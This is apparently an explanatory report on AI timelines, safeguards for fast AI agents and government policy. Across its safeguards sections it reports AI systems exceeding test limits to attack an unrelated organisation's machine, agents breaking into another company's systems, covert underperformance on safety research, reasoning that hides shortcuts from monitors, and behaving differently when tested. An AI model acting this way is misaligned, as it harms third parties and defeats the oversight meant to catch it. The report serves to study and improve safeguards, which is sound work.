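The agents have contributed less to ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, researchers working on pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that a person came up with the main idea, but that it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

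These figures make early automation of AI research easier to believe, but they don't show whether Erdil or Kokotajlo is right. The two disagree mostly about what happens after agents can do the research. At that point, there would be no human work left to automate, and further gains would have to come from the feedback loop.

### The lead-time argument

People can work on what has to be ready for human-level AI without knowing when it will arrive. The arrival date still matters because each safeguard has a lead time, which is the time from the decision to build it until it works.

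Suppose engineers start on a safeguard in December 2026 and need two years. On Erdil's figures, there is about a 20% chance that it comes too late for an intelligence explosion. On Kokotajlo's, the chance is over 50%. Let $p$ be the chance of being too late, $B$ the benefit of having the safeguard in time and $C$ its cost. The project is worth starting if

$$(1-p)\,B > C$$

The benefit has to be at least 1.25 times the cost with Erdil's 20% chance of being late, and at least twice the cost with a 50% chance. The two men's estimates differ by a factor of more than two, but any project worth three times its cost is justified under both. A government that accepted Erdil's forecast would still seem to have reason to prepare. Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo don't think the gap between them is huge, and that they think people need a workable plan in either case.

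The formula oversimplifies by treating the benefit as the same whenever human-level AI arrives. A safeguard that engineers finish in 2028 may be obsolete by 2040. If forecasts put its arrival late, engineers therefore need to design safeguards they can update, or expect a smaller benefit.

Forecasts matter more when two projects compete for the same people. Suppose a rough monitoring tool takes one year to build, and a much better one takes five years but is twice as valuable. Ord gives about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, so the five-year tool has an 80% chance of being ready in time and is clearly the better choice. If the chance of transformative AI is instead 50% every two years, the five-year tool has only about an 18% chance of being ready in time, and the one-year tool has twice its expected value. A group with enough people for both should probably start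 both, since nobody knows which probability is right.

Ord thinks people plan badly when they reduce a broad forecast to a single year. In March, Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that transformative AI would arrive during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. By this forecast, an official who planned only for the most likely term would have had a 65% chance of being unprepared.

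### A century of change in a decade

The lead-time argument is stronger if AI also speeds up other technologies. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, expect that it will. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years.

They estimate that the amount of cognitive work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as total human research, which grows by less than 5% a year. This difference hardly matters while AI's share is small. But if AI did 1% as much research as people and its output grew tenfold each year, well below their estimate, it would match the human total after two years and do ten times as much after three.

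MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the possible result by compressing the century after 1925 into a decade. In their version, the Manhattan Project begins in October 1926 and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed even a 24-hour limit would have led to a much riskier decision.

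If everything sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner, but people and many of their institutions wouldn't speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of normal technological change during which everybody is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. They also cite the approval of COVID-19 vaccines in the United States. A key advisory meeting took place almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the regulator had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. At ten times the usual rate of progress, a month's wait would cover ten months of change, and a treaty that took five years to negotiate would have to deal with 50 years of new technology by the time countries signed it.

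MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to accelerate more in mathematics and computer science than in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. Erdil's doubts about the feedback loop also partly apply to their argument, which assumes that AI research effort will keep growing quickly after AI matches people. But the case for preparing early doesn't depend on a tenfold acceleration. Even if the pace of progress only doubled, the negotiators would face ten years of change in five, and most of them already struggle to keep up with the current pace.

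### Which problems can wait for better AI?

If superintelligence is coming, one could try to solve only the alignment problem now and leave everything else to the aligned superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is right for some problems. A chemist who screens drug candidates by hand today may save lives in the next few years, but the work will matter little once AI can search far faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse also see limited value in preparing now for advanced nanotechnology, which would probably come late, though they would like at least a few people to develop expertise in it.

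Other problems arise too early for more advanced AI to help solve them. A politician or company leader might use moderately capable AI to seize power, and a later superintelligence couldn't restore the balance of power if that person controlled it. AI might also disrupt public debate before anyone could use it to repair the damage.

Sometimes the opportunity to solve a problem comes long before the problem does. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms may influence how large their drone armies become. The last major agreement on outer space has hardly changed in nearly 60 years. AI researchers can refuse to work for companies that cross certain lines, but they will lose most of that influence once AI does their job. And if people are still in charge after superintelligence arrives, their decisions will depend partly on what they have already learned, because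 even a very good tutor can't give a minister years of background in a week.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will build superintelligence first. Suppose the United States and China could agree that whichever built it first would leave the other 20% of the world's power and resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that both should prefer a guaranteed 20% to a 20% chance of having everything. But a country that had already won, or knew it would, would have no selfish reason to share, so better forecasts would make this agreement harder to reach.

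People can also affect how soon AI becomes useful for these problems, who can use it and what advice it gives. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that civil servants doing sensitive work in the United States and Britain can't easily use the most powerful models available to the public. Security reviews, contracts and training all take time, and officials can't benefit from superintelligent AI if they aren't allowed to use it or don't trust it enough to take its advice.

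This argument is strongest for problems that depend on human agreement, trust or terms of office, because a faster computer can't do much about them. It is weaker for purely technical problems. For example, a company might reasonably expect AI to write better monitoring software in 2028 than its engineers can write today, but it would still need something to monitor the AI that writes that software.

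### When work on a future risk is most useful

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) compares the value of an hour's work done early with the value of the same hour done late. The main reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness, which means that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Someone might spend a decade on one approach to AI safety and then discover that another part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway.

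Several considerations favour starting early:

- If a field is heading in the wrong direction, it wastes less effort by turning sooner.
- Training and better organisation pay off over more years when they come first.
- An hour spent recruiting others early on might yield a hundred hours of work later.
- Some research has to happen in sequence, like the storeys of a skyscraper, so adding people at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord was least certain about this one, because examples from business suggested that it called for a start of only a couple of years.

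He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 would have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction could have ten times the value. He therefore advised spending the next decade mostly on building up people and resources, and doing more of the research on particular risks afterwards.

That decade is over, and researchers can now study the systems they are worried about, or at least close relatives of them. In 2014, the surveys Ord relied on gave a median date of 2040 or 2050, and nobody had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. By Ord's reasoning, the balance has since shifted towards direct work, though not completely. He still argues in *Broad Timelines* that projects that take a long time to have an effect are underrated. A book, for example, takes about five years to have an effect,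 but a one-in-five chance of being too late reduces its expected value by only a fifth.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes state risks from transition risks. A state risk, such as the danger of an asteroid strike, comes from remaining in a certain condition, so it adds up over time. A risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 1% over ten years and 9.5% over a hundred. A transition risk comes from a particular change, such as the first arrival of superintelligence, and has no fixed relation to how long the change takes. Running across a minefield twice as fast doesn't halve the danger, and someone with a map can cross more safely at either speed.

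A transition risk depends mainly on how well prepared people are when the change begins. The same preparation is just as useful in 2040 as in 2028, provided that the dangers haven't changed. The distinction is less clear for present AI, because a company that runs thousands of agents with weak monitoring is also in a risky state. Each month gives the agents another chance to do what OpenAI's agents did in July. Better monitoring reduces that risk immediately and may also help with the transition, so its value depends less on the forecast than the value of a safeguard meant only for superintelligence.

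### The case for waiting

Safeguards designed early can be wrong for the systems that are eventually built. Anyone who designed safeguards before 2017 had never seen a transformer, and Ord notes that AI could change just as much in the next nine years. Early rules can also preserve mistakes for a long time, since agreements can last for decades, as the Outer Space Treaty has.

Whether a rule helps or harms may even depend on when transformative AI arrives. US export controls limit China's access to advanced AI chips. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the controls may preserve an American lead through the critical period. If it arrives in 2035, Ord thinks they may well have backfired, because China will have had 13 years and a strong incentive to build its own chip industry.

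Waiting a year to start the two-year safeguard makes it more likely to come too late, so the extra year of evidence would have to make the safeguard more valuable to compensate. If the chance of an intelligence explosion is the same each year, Erdil's figures imply that the delay raises the chance of being too late from 20% to about 28%, and the safeguard would have to be about 12% more valuable. If the chance is 50% over two years, it would have to be 41% more valuable. An improvement of 12% seems quite achievable for research on a technology that changes this quickly. Someone who agrees with Erdil could therefore defend delaying some projects, while someone who agrees with Kokotajlo would need a very good reason to delay.

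The case for waiting assumes that waiting produces useful evidence. Evidence about how systems work does improve as they get closer to human level, but evidence about the date may not improve soon enough. Patel's forecast shortened from most of a decade to a couple of years within about three months, which is much less time than it takes to pass a law or train a specialist. Forecasts also move in both directions. Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace 99% of remote jobs was once 2027. He later pushed it back, and by November 2026 he expected superintelligence the following year. A safety programme that started and stopped with each revision would struggle to finish its work.

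Arrival may not be a clear event either. Ord compares it to walking up a mountain into a cloud. The mist thickens gradually, so the walkers can't say exactly when they entered the cloud, although they can all agree later that they are above it. People who wait for everyone to agree that human-level AI has arrived may wait until it is too late for preparation to make a difference.

### What is worth doing under any forecast

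Mowshowitz argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026) that a plan is bad if it assumes superintelligence can't arrive in 2027 or if it fails when superintelligence takes longer. Several kinds of measures avoid both problems.

- Monitoring, and clear rules about who can stop a test, help with agents that companies already run. OpenAI needed both in July.
- Governments can give officials secure access to good models and train them to use it. The officials benefit at once, and they will be less likely to waste the first months of a crisis on procurement.
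- Legislators can attach review dates to rules about AI, so that a mistake expires unless somebody renews it.
- Experts and money that can move between problems keep their value when a forecast turns out wrong. Ord made this point about general-purpose resources in 2014.

Governments and companies can also agree in advance on a trigger, so that their response depends on what AI can do rather than on the year. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the intelligence explosion could officially begin when AI has automated 50% of the work of machine learning researchers. A trigger like this would help with the danger they call boiling the frog, in which each advance looks too modest to justify a response.

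The measurement would have to be much more exact than that. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them. That figure seems close to the trigger, but it excludes all the work the researchers didn't delegate. Anthropic, according to Patel, reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. Neither figure is the share of all research work that AI has automated. A company that wanted to avoid the trigger could choose whichever measure gave the lower figure. OpenAI says AI developers should have to track and report such indicators. The reports would be more useful if every developer had to measure the same thing.

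Not every good project meets Mowshowitz's standard. A new research field or doctoral programme would do little for people facing superintelligence in 2027, but it could be extremely valuable in 2038. The July interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) discusses mistakes such as using "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual, and choosing a plan to minimise regret when another would do more good. The whole set of projects has to cover both early and late arrival, but a single project can focus on one. Ord thinks that the world at large does too little about early arrival, while people who already work on AI safety may do too little about late arrival. If he is right, a government should probably spend its next dollar on something it can finish by 2028, and a foundation that already funds a lot of urgent work might do better to pay for some doctorates.

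## What technical safeguards have been proposed for systems faster than people?

Engineers have proposed six main kinds of safeguard. Most let people make decisions at their own pace before the agent acts. Software can then apply those decisions as fast as any agent works, but only to situations somebody foresaw. AI monitors might catch problems that nobody foresaw, but they are less dependable. METR reviewed one leading company's models in October 2026 and thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because the safeguards had been shown to work.

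| Safeguard | What it watches | What triggers it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset limits | Things software can count, such as spending | A number that people chose beforehand | Slows, pauses or stops the agent |
| Human decisions at chosen points | Actions that are risky or hard to undo | The agent reaches such an action | Makes the agent wait for a person |
| Permission checks | Actions with legal effects, such as payments | Every such action | Allows it, blocks it or passes it to a person |
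| AI monitors | Actions, messages and reasoning | Something that looks suspicious | Raises an alert or stops the task |
| Readable reasoning | What agents write as they work | A reader notices a bad plan | Gives an early warning |
| Alignment training | Nothing during the task | Nothing during the task | Makes the agent less inclined to do harm |

### Limits set in advance

A cap on rate or spending limits the damage an agent can do before anybody notices. If a purchasing agent can spend at most $200 an hour and its manager checks the accounts every eight hours, a mistake can cost at most $1,600 between checks, however fast the agent thinks. Unlike the errors in the delayed-feedback model, an error under a cap can grow only by a fixed amount per hour, so a late correction still works, though more damage is done before it.

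Automatic halts, like those in financial markets, can work in stages. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework includes a "containment ladder", in which software first slows down the agent's use of tools, then cuts it off from sensitive resources, and shuts it down permanently only in critical cases. Anthropic's service for running groups of agents limits how many can work at once and how many levels deep they can delegate. These safeguards have to run where the agent can't change them, so Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends putting shutdown switches in the surrounding infrastructure, not in the agent.

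Noticing a harmful action late matters less if people can still undo it. Google Cloud suggests "undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that an operator can reverse them together. This works for edited files, but not for a payment to a thief or a document that strangers have already read. An operator could delay such actions by ten minutes, but this helps only if a person or a program checks them in that time.

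Limits also fail when people set them up wrongly. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes a cybersecurity test from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. The model accidentally broke its target, which made the task impossible. It tried eight times to exit but couldn't, so it looked for other ways to finish and attacked an unrelated organisation's machine, where it gained administrator access and viewed one person's private information.

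A working network block would have prevented the attack, and a working exit probably would have too. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic has since strengthened its test environments and temporarily stopped many tests that give models internet access. It also monitors the remaining web-search tests in real time.

### Human decisions only at chosen points

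AI developers, government safety institutes and academics met in Singapore in May 2026, and more than 100 contributors from 13 countries produced a consensus on AI safety. One of its ten principles for managing agents is that, because people can't approve every action in a long chain, they should decide at a few points, chosen according to how risky, sensitive and reversible the action is. In between, they can watch and step in, review finished work in batches, or have AI help them check it.

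The IMDA names four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and any boundary the user has set. OpenAI designed Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, with similar checks. It asks for approval before taking actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to keep watching on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks.

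A reviewer who can check 84 actions a day could cover about 8% of the output of an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day. How well the safeguard works then depends mostly on whether that 8% includes the dangerous actions.

The consensus also recommends giving agents more freedom as they prove reliable. This reduces how much people have to review, but a good record on routine work is weak evidence about rare, dangerous cases. An agent that has handled 10,000 small refunds correctly might still mishandle a transfer of a million dollars. Users seem to relax their supervision similarly. Anthropic found that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. That may be a sensible use of their time, as long as they can still tell when to interrupt.

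### When should an agent ask?

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models oversight as a game between an AI agent and a person. A finished AI system, left unchanged, proposes an action. A control layer around it then chooses to *play* (go ahead) or *ask*, while the person simultaneously chooses to *trust* or *oversee*. The person can replace the action or shut the system down only if the control layer asks and the person oversees. Otherwise, the action goes ahead.

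Their main theorem is about whether an agent that prefers to act alone will harm the person by doing so. Let $V_{AI}$ and $V_H$ be the total reward that the agent and the person can expect from a given situation onwards. The theorem needs two assumptions:

1. The game is a Markov potential game, which means that a single shared score $\Phi$ tracks both players' incentives. If either player changes strategy, that player's expected reward changes by exactly as much as $\Phi$ does. Each player's reward is then $\Phi$ plus a private term that depends only on what the *other* player does:

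$$V_{AI} = \Phi + U_{AI}(\text{person's strategy}) \qquad V_H = \Phi + U_H(\text{agent's strategy})$$

2. When the agent switches from asking to playing, $U_H$ doesn't fall. Overman and Bayati call this the ask-burden assumption. It rules out cases in which the person benefits from the questions themselves, beyond what $\Phi$ already counts.

Under these assumptions, if the agent does at least as well by playing as by asking in some situation, the person does at least as well too. This is because the person's strategy hasn't changed, so $U_{AI}$ hasn't either, and the agent's whole gain must come from $\Phi$. The person's reward changes by that same gain plus the change in $U_H$, which isn't negative by the second assumption.

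The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. The simplest way to satisfy them is to give the agent and the person the same reward, so anything good for the agent is good for the person by definition. Overman and Bayati present the assumptions as a specification for designers to meet, not as a fact about existing agents. They also prove a weaker result for agents whose interests differ somewhat from the person's. If the two expected rewards never differ by more than $\delta$, the person is certain to gain from the agent's independence only when the agent gains more than $2\delta$. For an agent with very different aims, $\delta$ is large, so the agent must gain a lot before the person is guaranteed to gain at all.

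The shared reward in their first experiment subtracts 50 for an unsafe action, 0.1 for asking and 0.1 for overseeing. If a check always prevents the unsafe action, it is worth its cost of 0.2 whenever the chance of one exceeds

$$\frac{0.2}{50} = 0.4\%$$

If waiting for a person caused a greater loss, say 5 per check, the threshold would be 10%. Designers can therefore include the value of lost time in the agent's decision, but if they set that value high, the agent will seldom ask.

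Two further theorems concern the shared reward. The first applies if the players have any completely safe way to play. One of the safe ways then uses the least oversight, and neither player alone can reduce the oversight further without giving up safety. The second theorem limits how much worse the agent does at its original task. If each correction lowers its performance by at most $\varepsilon$, the total loss is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the weight of each step relative to the one before it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is $100\varepsilon$.

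In the first experiment, an agent learned a route across a simulated map, and Overman and Bayati then put lava in its way. The overseer could recognise danger but didn't know the goal, so it corrected the agent by choosing a safe step at random. Violations fell from about 15% to zero during training, although both players still intervened on 28.2% of steps. The second experiment used office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. On 30 tasks not used in training, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky points and 3.9% of the safe ones.

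The "human" in the second experiment was another language model, which chose to oversee at 99.8% of the risky points. A busy person might be much less attentive. The players also learned from tasks in which someone had already marked the risky points, and real work doesn't come with such labels.

The model gives the person no way to override an agent that chooses to play. Overman and Bayati chose this to represent settings where stopping an agent by force is impractical or too expensive, which may well include those with very fast agents. Safety then depends entirely on the agent's willingness to ask. The scheme is meant for cooperative agents whose users trust them too much or can't keep up, so it would need other safeguards if an agent worked against its user.

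### Legal checks before an agent acts

Blycha and colleagues proposed the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a system of registered agents, in November 2026. A component called a legal interlock checks every action that has legal consequences, whether or not the agent asks for permission. It compares the action with the contracts and instructions that apply, then allows it, denies it or passes it to a person. The interlock can run outside the AI model, so its rules stay the same if a company replaces the model.

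Suppose a company tells its bank's AI agent to pay a supplier at another bank. The agent's interlock checks the payment against the agent's limit, the company's instruction and the contract between the banks. If the amount is over the limit, the interlock must query a central control system before releasing the money. The other bank's agent has its own interlock, which runs the same version of the shared terms. A contract can also require several parties' interlocks to approve an action before it happens.

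If the company withdraws its instruction, the agent and any agents working under it lose their authority. But an organisation that hasn't heard about the withdrawal may keep accepting the agent's credential until it expires. At 100 transactions per minute, a credential that lasts an hour allows up to 6,000 unauthorised transactions, while one that lasts 30 seconds allows up to 50. A short-lived credential needs frequent renewal, which makes the agent more dependent on a working connection.

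Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation as an open question. The closest evidence they cite comes from Ben Kereopa-Yorke and Rodrigo Praino of Flinders University in Australia, who tested a similar layer of fixed rules around four leading models. The rules required the models to cite approved sources, and high-risk questions were refused or sent to a person. Across about 12,600 scored answers, all four models did better with the rules than without them. In an earlier study of ten models, the gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates shrank from 95.9 percentage points to 21.9. A small model with the rules was better at refusing the right questions than any leading model without them.

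Both studies tested answers to public-sector questions, and Kereopa-Yorke and Praino don't recommend the system for agents. Legal rules that depend on judgement are also hard to automate. Software can apply a payment limit more easily than a duty to take reasonable care. An agent can also cause harm without exceeding its authority, as the two purchasing agents did when they bid up the price of a scarce part. The checks work only where people use them, and they would do little to stop agents that break into a computer instead of presenting a credential, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

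### AI monitors that work at the speed of the agents

An AI monitor can review agents' actions and writing almost as fast as the agents produce them, and can notice problems that no rule describes. Google uses one for its Gemini 4 Argon model. According to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained*, the monitor follows Argon's reasoning and actions during a task and can stop the task if Argon goes beyond what the user intended. Under the Singapore principles, monitoring should run independently of the agent so that it doesn't rely on the agent's account of its work.

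False alarms are a problem for monitors when harm is rare. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions but wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand. It would raise about 1,009 alerts a day, and only nine would be real. Checking them all would take twelve reviewers a full day, at about 84 alerts each. If the monitor instead stops the agent automatically, people can respond more slowly, but it will interrupt about 1,000 harmless tasks a day.

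Ideally, people would correct the AI's mistakes and the AI would correct theirs. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested this with 416 people and 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was safe. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, answered 62.5% correctly, and Anthropic's model Sonnet answered 65.3%. The groups and the model often made different mistakes, so a judge who always chose the correct answer when either gave it would have scored 78.0%. Errors also overlapped less between people and an AI model than between two AI models, so adding a person could help more than adding another model.

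Real methods for choosing between the two answers captured almost none of this potential. Shi and colleagues tried them in 260 combinations of tasks and settings. On average, even the best method in each combination scored 0.3 percentage points below the better of the person and the AI working alone.

Giving people AI assistance didn't solve this either. On questions that Sonnet had got wrong, people who saw up to three of its suggested answers were right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for people without help. They did better on questions that Sonnet had got right, so their overall score hardly changed. They also recognized unsafe detailed plans less often, 81.2% of the time compared with 89.7% without help. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't prove the assistance caused the difference. If it did, it made reviewers worse at catching the AI's mistakes, which is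 the main reason to have reviewers.

An AI supervisor that helps in one setting can fail in another. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Claude ran a vending machine in Anthropic's office and lost money, partly because it sold metal cubes below cost. A later version with better models and tools, and a second agent as "CEO", did much better there. But at *The Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. A simple rule against selling below cost would have prevented the giveaway.

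The monitor could also develop goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose using a "Scientist AI", a system that makes predictions but doesn't pursue goals. It would estimate the probability that an action breaks the safety rules under any plausible interpretation, and block the action if that probability was too high.

### Keeping reasoning and messages readable

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. A reader may spot a bad plan there before the first harmful action, which gives people more time to intervene. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, from the newsletter of Google DeepMind's alignment team (gdmalignment, 2026), explains that models tend to think in ordinary language because they learned from so much of it. The team has built an automatic test of how readable that reasoning is.

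Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

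Other developers have had related problems. In a heading in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". Reasoning can also be misleading without such pressure. Anthropic's researchers have found that models sometimes give a logical argument for an answer they took from a hint.

Monitoring a model's reasoning still seems worthwhile. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's safety report, concludes that Argon's reasoning is readable by default. Argon can often defeat this kind of monitoring when it has a motive to, but it then does worse on hard tasks. If that holds for other models, monitoring works best on hard tasks, which presumably include most ways of causing a catastrophe. Google DeepMind's team nevertheless thinks developers should prepare for a time when they can no longer monitor models this way.

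A developer can also require agents to write to one another in words, which has much the same benefits and limits.

### Alignment before deployment

Alignment training is meant to produce an agent that doesn't attempt the harmful actions the other safeguards are meant to catch. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues report experiments on older Claude models. After they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why.

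When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, its score improved on that test but not in separate audits. It seems to have learned how to handle that kind of case, while the model that gave advice learned something more general. But in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jack Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

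A score of zero on a test is also weak evidence about very rare failures. If an agent passes $n$ independent tests without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at the usual 95% confidence. The thousand agents in an earlier example had to cause harm no more than once in 100 million actions. Testers would need about 300 million tests without a failure to show that the agents met this standard.

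The tests would also have to resemble real use. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's models sometimes recognised they were in a test and behaved differently. Anthropic thinks the models may do this more consistently than researchers believe.

### How well do these safeguards work now?

According to *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long and covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. In it, Anthropic claims that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low, according to a heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

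METR gives its reasons in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess is that Anthropic is right about the risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, and much less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. It calls the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and isn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

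This is modest reassurance about current models and less about later ones, because limited capability will protect people less as models improve. There are also gaps in how companies apply their safeguards. thezvi's list of topics from the risk report includes an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that the company's monitors mostly failed to catch a model doing worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

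The Singapore contributors believe that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. The January test supports this, since blocking a computer's internet access is an established technique. Monitors' failure to catch underperformance is harder to fix and needs better methods, because a monitor has to judge how good the work could have been.

### Which safeguards give up speed?

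This table is for a hypothetical agent that completes a task in an hour with 1,000 actions, 50 of which are hard to undo. The times per check are only illustrative, but they show how large the differences can be.

| Safeguard | Time per check | Time added to the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Preset limits that the agent stays within | Negligible | Almost none |
| Permission check on every action | 0.05 seconds | 50 seconds |
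| AI monitor on the 50 actions that are hard to undo | 2 seconds | 100 seconds |
| AI monitor on every action | 2 seconds | 33 minutes |
| Human approval of the 50 actions that are hard to undo | 5 minutes | 4 hours 10 minutes |

If a person would need 8.5 hours for the same task, having a person approve each of those 50 actions would cut the agent's speed advantage from 8.5 times to about 1.6. If a reviewer judged them in five batches, spending five minutes on each, the agent would still be six times as fast. Batches only work if each action can wait until the rest of its batch is ready, and they leave the reviewer just 30 seconds per action.

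Alignment training doesn't slow a system down while it is running, but it can delay a model's release. Requiring messages that people can read doesn't slow down today's agents, which already use text, but it would prevent developers from using the faster exchange of internal states. Developers would find that exchange hard to give up if their competitors had adopted it.

The least burdensome safeguard is probably to let software check routine actions and make the agent wait for a person only when a mistake would be serious and permanent. Someone still has to decide in advance which actions those are, and reviewers often disagree about how risky an action is.

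## What have governments been asked to do, and what have they done?

By December 2026, California and the European Union required the largest AI developers to document how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents. New York and Illinois were about to follow. AI companies and researchers have asked governments for more, including independent tests, expert staff and the legal power to keep a dangerous model off the market. The US federal government has mostly relied on voluntary promises.

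### Why legislation lags behind AI

Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares the speed of AI and politics to that of the hobbits and Treebeard in *The Lord of the Rings*. Treebeard, a wise, tree-like creature, needs a full day to say hello to another tree, and the hobbits struggle to get him to defend his forest in time. In four years, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while Congress can take several years to pass one law. Amodei thinks even the steps policymakers are now taking are at least a year behind.

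He doesn't think governments should always act faster, because they can misuse their grave powers. In 2023 and 2024, he also thought detailed safety rules would probably miss the real dangers. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures, partly to collect evidence for better rules later.

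By June 2026, Amodei had decided there was enough evidence to justify rules like those the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to certify aircraft in the United States. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Under the rules he wants, developers would have to put their most advanced models through technical tests and audits, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

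The comparison with aircraft is imperfect because a manufacturer can keep an untested plane on the ground, while an AI system can cause harm during testing, as when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. A check before release would come too late to prevent that kind of accident, so the rules also have to cover what developers do with models internally.

### Who is making proposals, and what they might gain

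Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* alongside the essay. The framework would apply to developers that train models with more than $10^{25}$ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Its rules would bind both Anthropic and its main rivals, but companies that already publish risk reports would have less to change.

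In April, OpenAI published "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age". OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* lists the paper's 11 ideas about the economy and nine about safety and accountability. The company calls them "intentionally early and exploratory". Some would plainly help its business, such as treating access to AI as essential infrastructure and expanding the electricity grid. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, points out that OpenAI was facing more competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required audits and incident reports, but its list now includes both.

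The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, doesn't sell AI. Its 23 recommendations appear in a report by Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* They wrote it after more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to prepare to limit the pace of automated AI research. Fist and colleagues wanted policies that would be worth having even if that research never became dangerous, so they set five criteria. A policy should:

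- target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks never appear
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse

The largest group, seven of the 23, is about keeping the United States ahead in AI. It includes stricter controls on chip exports and faster construction of data centres, so American AI companies would benefit too. Six more are about technology for checking that others keep an agreement.

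Forethought, the research group behind MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument about a century of change in a decade, has no product to sell either. Its preparedness list covers subjects that hardly any government works on, such as rights for digital minds and claims to resources in space. MacAskill and Moorhouse think much of this preparation would waste little if it turned out to be unnecessary. They compare waiting for certainty to buying home insurance after smoke starts coming under the kitchen door.

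### Seeing what developers do

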